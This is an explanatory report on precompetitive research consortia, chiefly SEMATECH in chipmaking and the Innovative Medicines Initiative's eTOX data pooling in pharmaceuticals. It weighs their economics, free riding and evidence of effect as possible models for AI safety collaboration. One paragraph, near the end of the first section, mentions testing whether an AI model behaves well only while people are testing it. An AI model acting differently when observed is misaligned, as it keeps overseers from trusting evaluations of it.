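# Precompetitive research consortia in semiconductors, pharmaceuticals and aviation as models for AI

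## What is precompetitive research, and why would rivals pay for it together?

Precompetitive research is research whose results rival firms are willing to share, because they expect to compete on what they later build with it. They usually organise it through a consortium, in which several firms fund or carry out the work together, often with public money as well. Japanese chipmakers ran well-known joint projects in the late 1970s, and American computer and semiconductor firms followed in the 1980s. Drug companies joined them around the turn of the century, when they began paying for public collections of human genetic data. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016), a legal study of such research, cites a survey that had counted fifty significant collaborations in the drug industry alone by 2010.

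Wafer size is a good example from chipmaking. Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and in the 1990s the industry wanted to move from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones. That required a new generation of manufacturing equipment, which chipmakers mostly buy from specialist suppliers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, explained at the symposium behind the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that the suppliers could not afford to develop separate new generations of machines for both sizes, so the chipmakers had to switch in "lock step". They could agree on a wafer size and still compete on the chips they made.

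Testing new compounds for kidney damage is a typical case in pharmaceuticals. Eighteen companies, which still compete on the drugs that pass such tests, worked through the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium to identify seven biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological process) that reveal kidney injury caused by a drug. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan then accepted the biomarkers for use in preclinical studies, the stage before human trials. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, add that companies went on to use them to reassess promising compounds they had earlier dropped. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman all ran public-private partnerships or programmes for them, so they had reasons to present the results favourably, but acceptance by three regulators is fairly strong evidence that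 the work was useful.

### A boundary that firms draw and move

The term "precompetitive" is used loosely and doesn't always refer to an early stage of research. Contreras and Vertinsky found no single accepted definition in the drug industry, though most versions mention results that are useful to everyone and give nobody much of an edge. They also found that the term has no standing in US antitrust law. The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) covers any collaboration among competitors towards goals that a group can reach more effectively and that could benefit everyone. This definition doesn't mention a stage of research, and it would include many ordinary business alliances.

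Firms seem to decide what counts as precompetitive by guessing how much they would lose by sharing it. At the workshop that the Institute of Medicine summarised, Pearl Huang of the drug company Merck declined to call its joint cancer project with AstraZeneca precompetitive, because success would give the partners "a huge competitive advantage". Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer gave a general rule: "Precompetitive is not what you've got, but what you do with it." He reasoned that the companies all read the same literature and take in the same data, so the data no longer set any of them apart.

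A firm making such guesses can overestimate the value of a secret. When Merck published the structure of the protein that one of its HIV drugs was designed to attack, many of its staff feared that this would hand rivals "the keys to the kingdom". A speaker at the workshop recalled that publication had no effect on Merck's HIV programme and moved the field forward. This is one anecdote from someone who favours sharing, and nobody was there to describe a disclosure that went badly.

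The boundary has also moved, in opposite directions in the two industries. Drug companies have pushed it towards the finished product. They once saw almost all of their research as competitive, according to *Donated chemical probes for open science* (2018), an account of companies giving away research compounds. *The Precompetitive Space* (Norman, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) proposed a partnership that would go as far as testing in patients whether a drug's presumed mechanism works. For antibiotics, where the commercial incentive is weak, Goldman and colleagues describe companies agreeing to collaborate even on the late trials that precede approval. Chipmakers moved it away from the product. SEMATECH, the American semiconductor consortium, first planned production lines running memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. Its members could not agree on what they wanted from the lines, and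 by Moore's account the consortium made little progress until it turned to the manufacturing tools they all needed. Some members left because they disliked the change.

### Four consortia

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology) in 1987, and the Department of Defense paid about half of its yearly budget of roughly $200 million. The members shared the results of work on manufacturing equipment and methods, while each still designed and sold its own chips.

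The European Union and the European drug industry's trade federation launched the Innovative Medicines Initiative in 2008 with a budget of €2 billion, half of it public. The companies contributed mostly staff time, equipment and materials rather than cash, and they pooled things they had long kept to themselves, including old reports on the toxicity of compounds (Laverty and Meulien, 2019, *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*).

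The Structural Genomics Consortium, founded in the early 2000s, works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help chemists design drugs. Drug companies help to pay for it even though it publishes its results without patenting them. Power's *Precompetitive Collaboration* lists it among the consortia in which Pfizer participates.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brought American airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the federal regulator together in the late 1990s to reduce fatal accidents. Its members share data on accidents and near misses and agree on measures to prevent them, so it is more a way to learn from one another's safety problems than a research programme.

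### Two reasons to pay together

A chipmaker that helps a supplier fix a faulty machine gets a better machine, and so does every rival that buys from that supplier. When one firm's research benefits firms that did not pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. Because each firm counts only its own share of the benefit, each spends less on such research than would be best for the industry as a whole. One motive for forming a consortium is to raise that spending by committing every member to pay for research that also helps the others. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, call this the commitment hypothesis. Their sharing hypothesis is that firms join to avoid duplicating work. If fourteen firms would each run the same tests on the same machine, they can run them once and split the cost.

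*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) is the standard analysis of the commitment motive. It models two firms that first decide how much to spend on research, which lowers their production costs, and then compete to sell the same product. Each firm's research also lowers the other's costs, by a fraction of its own saving. If that fraction is above one half, the firms spend more on research when they set the amounts together than when each decides alone, and if it is below one half, they spend less.

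A firm's research affects its rival in two ways. Some of the benefit leaks and lowers the rival's costs, but the firm's own lower costs let it take sales from the rival. In this model the two effects cancel when exactly half of the benefit leaks, which is why the turning point falls there. A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects the rival's profit, whereas two firms maximising their joint profit take it into account. If more than half leaks, the research does the rival more good than harm, so the pair choose more of it. If less than half leaks, they choose less, because part of each firm's reason for doing research alone was to take sales from the other.

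d’Aspremont and Jacquemin also looked at what happens when the firms coordinate their sales as well. With large spillovers they do still more research, because they keep more of the profit, but they produce less than they would if they cooperated on research alone. Of the arrangements compared, cooperating on research and competing on sales brings output closest to the level that is best for society. This is a neat theoretical defence of precompetitive research, although it comes from a model with two identical firms and simple linear costs, and the paper itself describes the analysis as "very partial".

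D’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in the *Erratum* to the same paper, argue that precompetitive research is presumably the leaky kind, since general results are harder to keep to oneself than a specific application. They did not measure this. If they are right, cooperation is likely to raise spending on the research that firms are most willing to call precompetitive.

When firms join a consortium to share research, a fall in research spending can be a sign that it is working. If N firms do a one-dollar project once between them instead of once each, the industry spends N − 1 dollars less and knows just as much. But sharing does not have to reduce spending, as Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited*. Suppose that two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before they can start on a product of their own, and that the total cost is too high for either to go ahead. If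 they split the preliminary work, each company's own project may become worth doing, and both then spend money they would otherwise have kept.

The two motives bear on whether taxpayers should contribute. Irwin and Klenow argue that the commitment motive can justify a subsidy, since firms are tempted to leave research to others when its results will spread. They argue that the sharing motive cannot, since firms already gain by cutting their own costs. Flamm and Wang think this is too sweeping, because even an invention that no other firm learns from can be worth more to society than to its inventor, who can rarely charge each user what it is worth to them. Their objection seems right, but it would apply to a lot of private research, so it is a weak argument for consortia in particular. Economists have studied the spending of SEMATECH's members to tell the two motives apart, but the results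 are disputed.

### The temptation to stay out

When research results leak to rivals, firms have a reason to cooperate, but each also has a reason to free ride, which means using the results of shared work without contributing. The harm this does depends on how the work is funded. In the theoretical work that Flamm and Wang review, a joint venture produces more useful research than any alternative if the firms commit to their funding together, and less than any alternative if each firm decides for itself how much to pay.

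A small calculation shows what a single firm faces. It is a simplification made here, which borrows part of a formula from Irwin and Klenow and adds a term for outsiders. Suppose that N members each pay dues of 1, and that the government adds λ for every unit they pay. Each unit of pooled research is worth θ to a member and γ to a firm outside. A firm that joins gets (1 + λ)θN and pays 1. If it stays out, the other N − 1 members carry on without it, and it gets (1 + λ)γ(N − 1) for nothing. Joining pays if

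(1 + λ)[θN − γ(N − 1)] > 1.

SEMATECH had fourteen members, and the government matched their dues one for one, so N = 14 and λ = 1. If θ is 0.1, a dollar of pooled research is worth ten cents to each member.

| Value of a pooled unit to an outsider (γ) | Net gain from joining | Gain from staying out | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.07 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 0.98 |
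| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

If outsiders get nothing, the left side is 2.8 and joining is easily worthwhile. If they get as much as members, the left side is 0.2 and the firm should stay out. Even in the last row, members get back 2.8 for every 1 they pay, but each would do better by staying out while the other thirteen ran the consortium.

The break-even point is at a γ of about 0.069, so this consortium can survive if outsiders receive up to roughly two thirds of what members do. Without the public match, the limit falls to under one third. When outsiders receive exactly what members receive, the condition becomes (1 + λ)θ > 1, regardless of the number of members. With a one-for-one match, θ would then have to exceed 0.5. Irwin and Klenow estimate that SEMATECH's θ must have been well below 0.36, because at that value members would have had no reason to continue their own research, and they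 did most of their research themselves. Their estimate assumes that a firm's own research and the consortium's are interchangeable. If the estimate is roughly right, SEMATECH had to withhold something from non-members or offer its members a benefit that the formula leaves out.

At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. The consortium dropped the rule in late 1991 after suppliers and outsiders complained, but members still had the right to buy the equipment first, which could put them six to nine months ahead. In a fast-moving industry, that early access may be most of what members get for their dues. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats γ as fixed, while in practice a result may be worth a lot to members this year and just as much to everybody next year.

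The formula also leaves out influence over the agenda. A member can steer the work towards its own problems, which raises its θ, and large firms are probably better placed to do so than small ones. Nor does the formula include reputation, or pressure from a government or regulator. Clark McFadden, who introduced the symposium session at which Moore spoke, thought that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, because its involvement made most companies feel that they could not risk being left out. The arithmetic also assumes that the other thirteen will go ahead regardless. If the consortium starts only when all fourteen sign, a firm chooses between a gain of 1.8 and nothing, so joining is the better choice even in the last row of the table.

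Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete hard for customers, staff and computing power, but they share some safety problems. Each needs to find out, for instance, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves well only while people are testing it. A good method for answering either question would probably be useful to all of them, much as the kidney tests were to the drug companies. But sharing a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models, and a company that regards safety as a selling point may not want its rivals to catch up. The question for AI is whether there is enough research that developers could share without giving up these advantages, and whether each would do better by paying for it than by waiting for the others to publish.

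## How did SEMATECH bring rival chipmakers together, and did it help them?

By the mid-1980s Japanese chipmakers had overtaken American ones in memory chips. American firms still designed good chips but were worse than Japanese firms at making them. Gordon Moore told the National Research Council symposium that Japanese companies got 98% of their wafers through the production line, while American companies managed 80 to 90%. With the same equipment, Japanese plants turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time. American customers had never asked for higher quality, and Moore suspected they didn't know it was available until Japanese firms sold it to them.

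Many people gave some of the credit for Japanese chipmakers' success to VLSI, a joint research project that the Japanese government had organised in the 1970s. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes the project's direct effect on Japanese firms as far from clear, but it gave the Americans a model to copy. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged his competitors to act together, and their trade association then asked the government for money. This was unusual for an industry that had wanted little from the government except orders for its products. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, warned that the industry's decline might threaten national security, because American strategy relied on having fewer weapons than the Soviet Union but more advanced ones, which needed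 chips.

There was also an economic argument for the consortium. In a Congressional Budget Office study, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, Webre (1987) pointed out that rivals could copy a better manufacturing method fairly easily, so chipmakers preferred to spend on new designs. They spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research, and their equipment suppliers spent another $500 million. The proposed consortium would have added about $250 million a year, raising the total by roughly a third. It actually received about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid just under half of that.

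### Dues, borrowed engineers and early access

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum made membership expensive for small firms. A company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of them, and one with $5 billion only 0.3%. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other smaller firms told reporters and researchers that they could not afford the dues, or could not spare their best engineers for a year. Irwin and Klenow add that such firms might have had little say over the research even as members. But some compulsory contribution was necessary to prevent free riding. A member also had to give two years' notice before leaving.

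About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, who spent between 6 and 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas. They did much of the research and then took the results back to their companies. When the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, surveyed executives of member firms in 1991, several said that technology spread most easily from person to person.

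The staff loans worked only if companies sent good people, and *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many did. The companies wanted full value for their dues, and SEMATECH's first two chief executives, Robert Noyce and William Spencer, pressed them hard to send strong staff. Some engineers still arrived with pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with the consortium's plans. SEMATECH also had to set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to control the contracts.

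Only American-owned chipmakers could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away the American arm of a Japanese company (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang). Foreign firms were not shut out entirely, because members could still form joint ventures with them and equipment suppliers could sell abroad.

Besides early access to new equipment, members at first had exclusive use of SEMATECH's know-how for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. SEMATECH later dropped both the two-year exclusivity and the one-year ban on selling equipment to outsiders. Most members stayed anyway, so they must have valued whatever advantage was left, or the influence and contacts that came with membership.

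The member companies ran the consortium, although the government helped fund it. Federal funds came as grants instead of contracts with fixed targets, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. The department's research agency, DARPA, had a seat on the board but no vote. SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, so it could not compete with its members.

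SEMATECH also let rivals compare their factories anonymously. In what CSIS calls blind benchmarking, members submitted about 50 performance measures, and each received the full set with only its own figures identified. One company found that it paid more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower rate with its supplier. Others learned that they were behind their competitors, which they might not have believed from any other source.

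### From shared recipes to shared suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to develop a manufacturing process of more than a hundred steps that members could take back to their own factories, a more ambitious goal than helping suppliers. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described three phases. The consortium would first show that it could make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale with features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). It would then move to 0.5 microns, using American equipment where possible, and finally aim for world leadership.

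But according to Ham and colleagues, the plan failed mainly because chipmakers did not want to share process technologies that were critical to their success in the market. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) also found that the original aims were hard to achieve and that the programme turned to generic technology and to equipment suppliers. Chipmakers had much less reason to be secretive about equipment, because its makers would sell the same machines to all of them.

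Contracts with suppliers grew from about 20% of SEMATECH's budget in 1988 to over 60% in 1991. DARPA was uneasy about giving up longer-term research, but industry controlled the agenda, so the change met no serious opposition. David Mowery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Research Council symposium that much of SEMATECH's success came from this ability to adapt. He doubted that a programme bound to its original goals from 1987 or 1988 could have done the same.

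Many of the suppliers were small companies with a single product. SEMATECH tested their machines, taught them quality control and paid for improvements. It also developed a model for estimating a machine's lifetime cost, including service and maintenance. Intel estimated that using the model more than halved the operating costs of one etching tool. SEMATECH also learned to test a single machine while simulating the rest of the production line by computer. The results were as accurate as those from a complete line and came 25% sooner.

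Secrecy remained a problem because the suppliers were rivals too, and they worried that their designs would leak to one another in the shared laboratory. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally letting them keep the intellectual property. SEMATECH could not save every supplier, however. It invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, but the company still closed.

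The research also became mostly short-term. About 80% of the funds went to projects meant to produce usable results in one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. *Collaborative R&D*, a review of American experience in Issues in Science and Technology, found that most industry-led consortia, including SEMATECH, did not focus on long-range research, although in theory they should be well suited to it because members together capture benefits that would escape any one of them. Companies seem to have agreed most readily on problems they already faced.

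Three of the fourteen members left because they disliked the new direction. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned work on processes for more advanced chips to give money to equipment companies. A consortium that tries to please fourteen rivals will probably settle on work that is less useful to some of them. AT&T also reportedly gave notice in 1994, but its chip business, by then part of Lucent, was still a member in 1998.

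### The roadmap and the end of public money

In later years, much of what SEMATECH's members shared was the industry's technology roadmap, which set out the improvements each new generation of chips would require and when they would be needed. Suppliers need to know this years in advance, because a machine that arrives late or fits only one customer's factory may never earn back its cost. The industry had begun drawing up such roadmaps before SEMATECH existed, but the consortium became a leader in the work, which grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

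CSIS credits SEMATECH with shortening the time between chip generations from three years to two. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that many observers credit collaborative planning for the industry's 15% annual growth. Better coordination between chipmakers and suppliers probably sped up progress, but demand for computers would have made the industry grow anyway, and neither source separates the effect of coordination from that of demand.

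Federal support lasted until fiscal 1996, and by then the government and the members had each contributed about $850 million. Moore recalled that the industry surprised Washington by deciding not to ask for more money. Ham and colleagues note that Congress had also become more sceptical of helping particular industries, so asking might not have worked.

Losing the subsidy made foreign members more attractive to SEMATECH, and the move to 300-millimetre wafers gave them a reason to join. Equipment for the new size was likely to cost more than $10 billion to develop, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size by subsidising suppliers and guaranteeing purchases, but both concluded that being first had not been worth the expense, and no company volunteered to lead this one. In 1995 SEMATECH set up a separate project for which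 thirteen American, European, South Korean and Taiwanese firms paid roughly $2 million each over eighteen months. The firms agreed on standards and tested the equipment, but left suppliers to pay for developing it.

The project did reduce waste. Factories had used ten systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers, and the American-led project and a parallel Japanese one agreed to accept only two for the new size. But the common timetable proved wrong. The old factories kept improving, an industry slump began in 1997, and chipmakers postponed large-scale production from 2000 to 2002. Suppliers who had kept to the schedule had spent $25 million or more on each new machine and had almost no buyers, while those who had ignored it were better off. Ham and colleagues conclude that an industry-wide plan can increase risk by leading companies to bet on the same plan. This is a serious drawback of cooperation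 that counting duplicated projects would not reveal.

SEMATECH formed an international subsidiary in 1998 and reorganised as International SEMATECH the next year. Foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the years of federal funding, and no Japanese chipmaker took part at first. In 2012 its members and partners still accounted for about half of the world's chip production, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*. It stopped being independent in 2015, when it became part of the Albany NanoCollege, a research centre in New York State. CSIS regards the loss of public money as a long-term weakness, and contrasts SEMATECH with IMEC, a Belgian research centre that still gets a quarter of its much larger budget from government.

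### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow made the best-known attempt to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members. They collected accounts for 71 American firms classified as semiconductor companies, including six founding members, and obtained 689 yearly observations between 1970 and 1993. After 1988, research spending as a share of sales rose less at member firms, from 10.5% to 11.4%, than at the others, where it rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

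New, research-heavy companies could explain some of that difference. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own earlier record, and allowed for its age, its spending in the previous year and changes affecting the whole industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Their middle figure of 1.4 points came to about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of research spending in the sample.

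They read this as a sign that members were duplicating less of each other's research. If SEMATECH's main purpose had been to commit firms to research they would otherwise have left to others, spending should have risen by up to 1% of sales, the share members paid in dues, but it appeared to have fallen. They also asked all fourteen current and former members directly. Of the five that replied, three reported no change in total research spending and two reported a reduction.

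Their model shows how large the saving might be. Suppose there are fourteen equal members, each paying 1% of its sales, and that the government doubles the money. The pool then equals 28% of one member's sales. If each pooled dollar replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 28θ points of sales. It pays one point in dues, so its total spending falls by 28θ − 1 points. Setting this equal to 1.4 gives

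θ = 2.4 / 28 ≈ 0.09.

On this calculation, which is this report's and not Irwin and Klenow's, a dollar of pooled research was worth about nine cents to each member and $1.20 to all fourteen together, so members would have gained slightly more than they spent even without the government's match.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that members are equal and pay the full 1%. The six members in the sample had average sales of about $3.5 billion in 1991, and 28% of that is nearly $1 billion, but SEMATECH's actual budget was about $200 million. Working in dollars gives a different result. If the six firms cut their total research by $300 million, they must have cut their own research by that amount plus their dues, which were at most $90 million. For a $200 million pool to replace that much research, θ would have to be between 0.25 and 0.33. The estimated fall in spending therefore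 fits a wide range of values for the research, all below the 0.5 at which a firm would join even if outsiders got everything that members got.

Another difficulty with the result is that a ratio of research to sales can fall because sales have risen, and members did well in these years. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to other firms, several times the research they supposedly saved, so something else must have been helping them. However, Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they left out Intel, the member most likely to have skewed them, and when they divided research by assets instead of sales. They found no clear effect on investment, and their productivity estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

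Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* used Irwin and Klenow's study to attack the General Accounting Office's favourable 1992 verdict. But Irwin and Klenow objected only to the subsidy, and they estimated that the consortium was saving its members money.

### Flamm and Wang's objections

Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang obtained some of the original data and redid the calculations. They found that the published table had swapped the headings for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. The estimate that weighted all firms equally was also misprinted as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, when it should have been about 0.01. They reproduced the fall of 1.53 points when larger firms counted for more, but could not reproduce most of the published margins of error.

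The printer's mistake matters because, on the corrected figures, the effect over the full period depends on giving more weight to large firms. Large members may really have saved more, since they had more research to cut and probably more influence over SEMATECH's programme. But a few big companies may also have been doing something unusual for unrelated reasons.

The choice of firms was another problem. Twelve of the 71 were not directly involved in making semiconductors, ten designed chips without manufacturing them, and eleven made only simple devices such as individual transistors. All six members belonged to a small group of broad-based chipmakers. When Flamm and Wang compared members only with others in that group, the estimates still pointed to lower spending but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Adding more specialised chipmakers made the fall statistically significant in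 only some versions of the analysis.

They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The margins of error became very large, when more data should have narrowed them, and Flamm and Wang concluded that the basic model was missing something important. Flamm had told the National Research Council symposium that the difference between members and non-members was roughly zero. In the published paper, he and Wang wrote that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' spending somewhat, to the extent that such exercises can be believed. A modest saving is still the best guess, but the $300 million figure has been repeated with much more confidence than the evidence supports.

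Flamm and Wang also argue that a fall in spending could not show what the research was worth or why firms joined. Coordination, too, can lower spending when spillovers are small, so a negative estimate is consistent with both of Irwin and Klenow's hypotheses. And if the savings raise profits, they may attract new companies that do their own research.

There is also a practical reason to doubt that SEMATECH removed all the duplication their model allows for. Issues in Science and Technology points out that a firm needs some research of its own to understand and apply what a consortium discovers. For example, an engineer who learned a better way to run an etching machine in Austin still had to get it working in their own company's plant.

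### Returns and share prices

Two other studies, both summarised by Flamm and Wang, looked at benefits more directly. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993, which is closer to what a company would want to know before joining. But they did not try to estimate the return to society, and a sample of completed projects is little help in judging how much money was lost on projects such as GCA.

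SEMATECH's own figures are much harder to trust. In a speech reported by the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor, the consortium's strategist, Randy Goodall, claimed an annual return of 540% and $2 billion in value to members over five years. CSIS cites members' reports of a 20-to-1 return. The two figures are far apart, and both come from people who had reason to defend the consortium.

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, Horrigan examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The announcements strongly raised the value of members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made chips and used them in their own products. They had little effect on Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD, which mainly sold chips. Some non-members appeared to gain as well.

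One plausible explanation is that cheaper manufacturing lowers chip prices, so a company that sells chips must pass much of the saving on to customers, while a computer maker keeps it. Investors' first reactions are weak evidence of technical value, but the pattern suggests that part of the benefit went to chip users and to firms that had paid nothing. This is a stronger argument for some public funding than anything in the research accounts.

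### What revived the industry?

American companies' share of the world chip market rose from 43% in 1988 to 48% in 1994, while Japanese companies' share fell from 46% to 36%. SEMATECH's admirers usually cite these figures, but the timing weakens their case. Irwin and Klenow show that the industry's profits had already begun to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was barely operating and still arguing over what to do.

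Irwin and Klenow think that three other changes may explain most of the American recovery. First, the dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper relative to Japanese ones. Second, the United States and Japan signed an agreement in 1986 meant to stop Japanese firms from selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices and to open Japan's own market. The Reagan administration enforced it with sanctions on Japanese products that contained chips. Third, memory chips, where Japan was strongest, were becoming less important than microprocessors, where American firms led. Intel had already left the main memory market. Mowery added Japan's long economic slump and the large-scale entry of chipmakers from outside Japan, which gave equipment suppliers new opportunities.

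CSIS says the recovery depended on joint research, trade policy and the companies' own investment, and calls questions about which mattered most "pointless". But those questions matter to anyone thinking of copying SEMATECH, because a government may be able to set up a consortium but unable to arrange a falling currency or a profitable new product. SEMATECH did no work on chip design, and its budget was only about 6% of what the firms in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991, so it is unlikely to have been the main reason Intel did well.

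SEMATECH's influence on manufacturing equipment is easier to believe. It spent most of its money there, and $200 million was large compared with what firms were already spending in that area. American equipment makers caught up with their Japanese rivals in 1992, soon after SEMATECH turned towards suppliers, and executives of member companies told the General Accounting Office that it had led them to buy more American machines. Some of the claims are still too generous. CSIS says equipment improvements driven by SEMATECH helped cut Japan's advantage in yield, the share of chips that work, from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991, but the consortium did not exist for the first two of those years and had little to offer for the next two.

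The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that most of its original members stayed, and private funding rose, after the federal subsidy ended. SEMATECH announced in mid-1994 that it would give up its federal funding, and members could leave on two years' notice, so any company that was there only for the matching money had time to leave. Ten of the original fourteen were still members in 1998. Members had contributed about $100 million a year while the government paid half the budget. In 1997 and 1998, according to Ham and colleagues, the annual budget averaged $160 million, all of it private.

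Foreign firms paid some of that, but the whole budget of the 300-millimetre project was only about $24 million a year before the consortium expanded internationally in 1998. The American members must therefore have been paying more than before, although dues were linked to sales and the industry had grown. These companies had their own laboratories and a good idea of what the work would cost in-house. Flamm and Wang, who trusted almost none of the statistics, considered the members' continued payments the one certain fact about SEMATECH's value.

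Those payments show that the consortium was worth its cost to the firms that stayed, but they don't show that taxpayers needed to spend $850 million on it. Almost no new American company joined, so private demand came mainly from the founders. Mowery thought the federal commitment was important at the start because it raised firms' expectations and encouraged them to commit. He questioned whether that required eight or nine years of grants, and suggested that a shorter programme or a long-term loan might have achieved the same thing.

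## How did the Innovative Medicines Initiative get drug companies to share data?

From 2008, the European Commission paid universities, small firms and other research groups in cash through the Innovative Medicines Initiative. The large drug companies in the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) matched the money mostly in kind, so the initiative, unlike SEMATECH, depended little on cash from its members. The planned budget was €5.3 billion over two phases, the second starting in 2014. The Innovative Health Initiative succeeded it in 2021 and added trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology as founding partners.

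The consultancy Prognos set out the second phase's accounts in the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), which also serves as the final evaluation of the older programme. The Commission committed €1,452 million, EFPIA's companies €1,300 million, and other partners, such as charities and technology firms, €203 million. About 88% of the private share was in kind. Universities received just over half of the Commission's money, non-profit research organisations 23%, and small and medium-sized firms 12%, while the large companies received none.

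In-kind matching made it cheap for a company to join, since it could contribute things it already had. An old safety report may cost little to share and still be useful to a dozen rivals. But it is hard to put a price on such a report, or to know whether a scientist on the project would have done much the same work anyway. The private side contributed €1.035 for every public euro, but this ratio doesn't show that public money attracted private research, because the rules required the two sides to contribute equally.

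### From a topic to a contract

Most projects in the second phase began with companies agreeing on a problem. Their experts discussed ideas in groups that included Commission officials, and companies then drafted the topic. They had to consult the Commission, representatives of the member states and a scientific committee before the initiative published it as a call for proposals. By then a group of companies had already committed to the work.

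Next, universities, small firms and patient organisations formed competing teams and applied. The winning team joined the waiting companies and wrote the full proposal with them. Sixteen of the 23 calls followed this two-stage procedure. In the others, companies and public researchers had to find each other and apply together from the start. Two-stage calls attracted a median of 27 proposals, compared with 8 for single-stage calls, probably because academic teams in two-stage calls did not have to recruit drug companies before applying.

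eTOX, a project from the initiative's very first call, shows what the partners then had to settle by contract. It started in January 2010 with 13 drug companies, 11 academic partners and 6 smaller firms. They wanted to put the companies' old animal toxicity studies into one database and use it to predict which new compounds would be harmful.

In most cases, participants owned what they had made. According to the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017), companies kept ownership of the studies they supplied. Lhasa Limited, a British charity that builds toxicology software, owned the database, and the software firm Molecular Networks owned the system for searching it. Researchers owned the predictive models they built. Novartis owned a tool for standardising medical terms and released it as open source.

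The partners could search the database, while the public got a small sample of 96 studies. After the grant ended in December 2016, the smaller firms began selling access to outsiders. A board of users set the fees, which depended partly on the customer's size and whether it contributed data. This was a sensible way to discourage free riding, because outsiders had to contribute money or data to get full access. The partners' original proposal covered none of this, and they later advised other projects to start planning earlier.

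### Pooling old toxicity studies

Drug companies test compounds on animals before giving them to people but publish few of the results. Many of the reports sat in archives as paper or PDF files. Cases and colleagues noted in *The eTOX data-sharing project to advance in Silico drug-induced toxicity prediction* that even the company that owned the reports sometimes found them hard to search. Companies had also regarded such data as part of their competitive advantage, according to the University of Vienna, one of the project's academic partners.

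Each company chose which reports to offer and which parts were confidential, and its lawyers cleared the reports. The company or a contractor then copied the findings into a standard format, and a program checked the entries for errors. Different laboratories described the same injury in different words, so experts mapped 105,000 terms to 7,300 preferred ones.

The data then went to Lhasa, which acted as the "honest broker", a trusted third party that held everyone's data and controlled who saw what. Lhasa signed a separate confidentiality agreement with each company. Members could install the finished system behind their own firewalls, so a company could look up a compound it was working on without revealing its interest to anyone.

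Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the database eventually held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds. A chemist with a new molecule could look up similar ones and see whether they had damaged the liver, for example. If a chemical fragment appeared unusually often among the harmful compounds, the chemist could change it and keep the rest of the molecule. One company found that, for more than 15% of the compounds in the database, another company had already worked on the same biological target. This helped it judge whether an injury came from acting on the target or from something specific to the molecule.

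Companies were nervous about taking part. Sanz and colleagues credit the legal agreements, the firewalls and the broker with reassuring them, but also mention trust built by working together, outside pressure to share data, and a snowball effect as more companies joined. The safeguards also let each company decide what was confidential, and the resulting delays kept the academics building models waiting for data. The eTOX Consortium recommended that future projects agree at the start on a minimum share of data to release. When the project ended, companies were still withholding the chemical structures of a quarter of the compounds.

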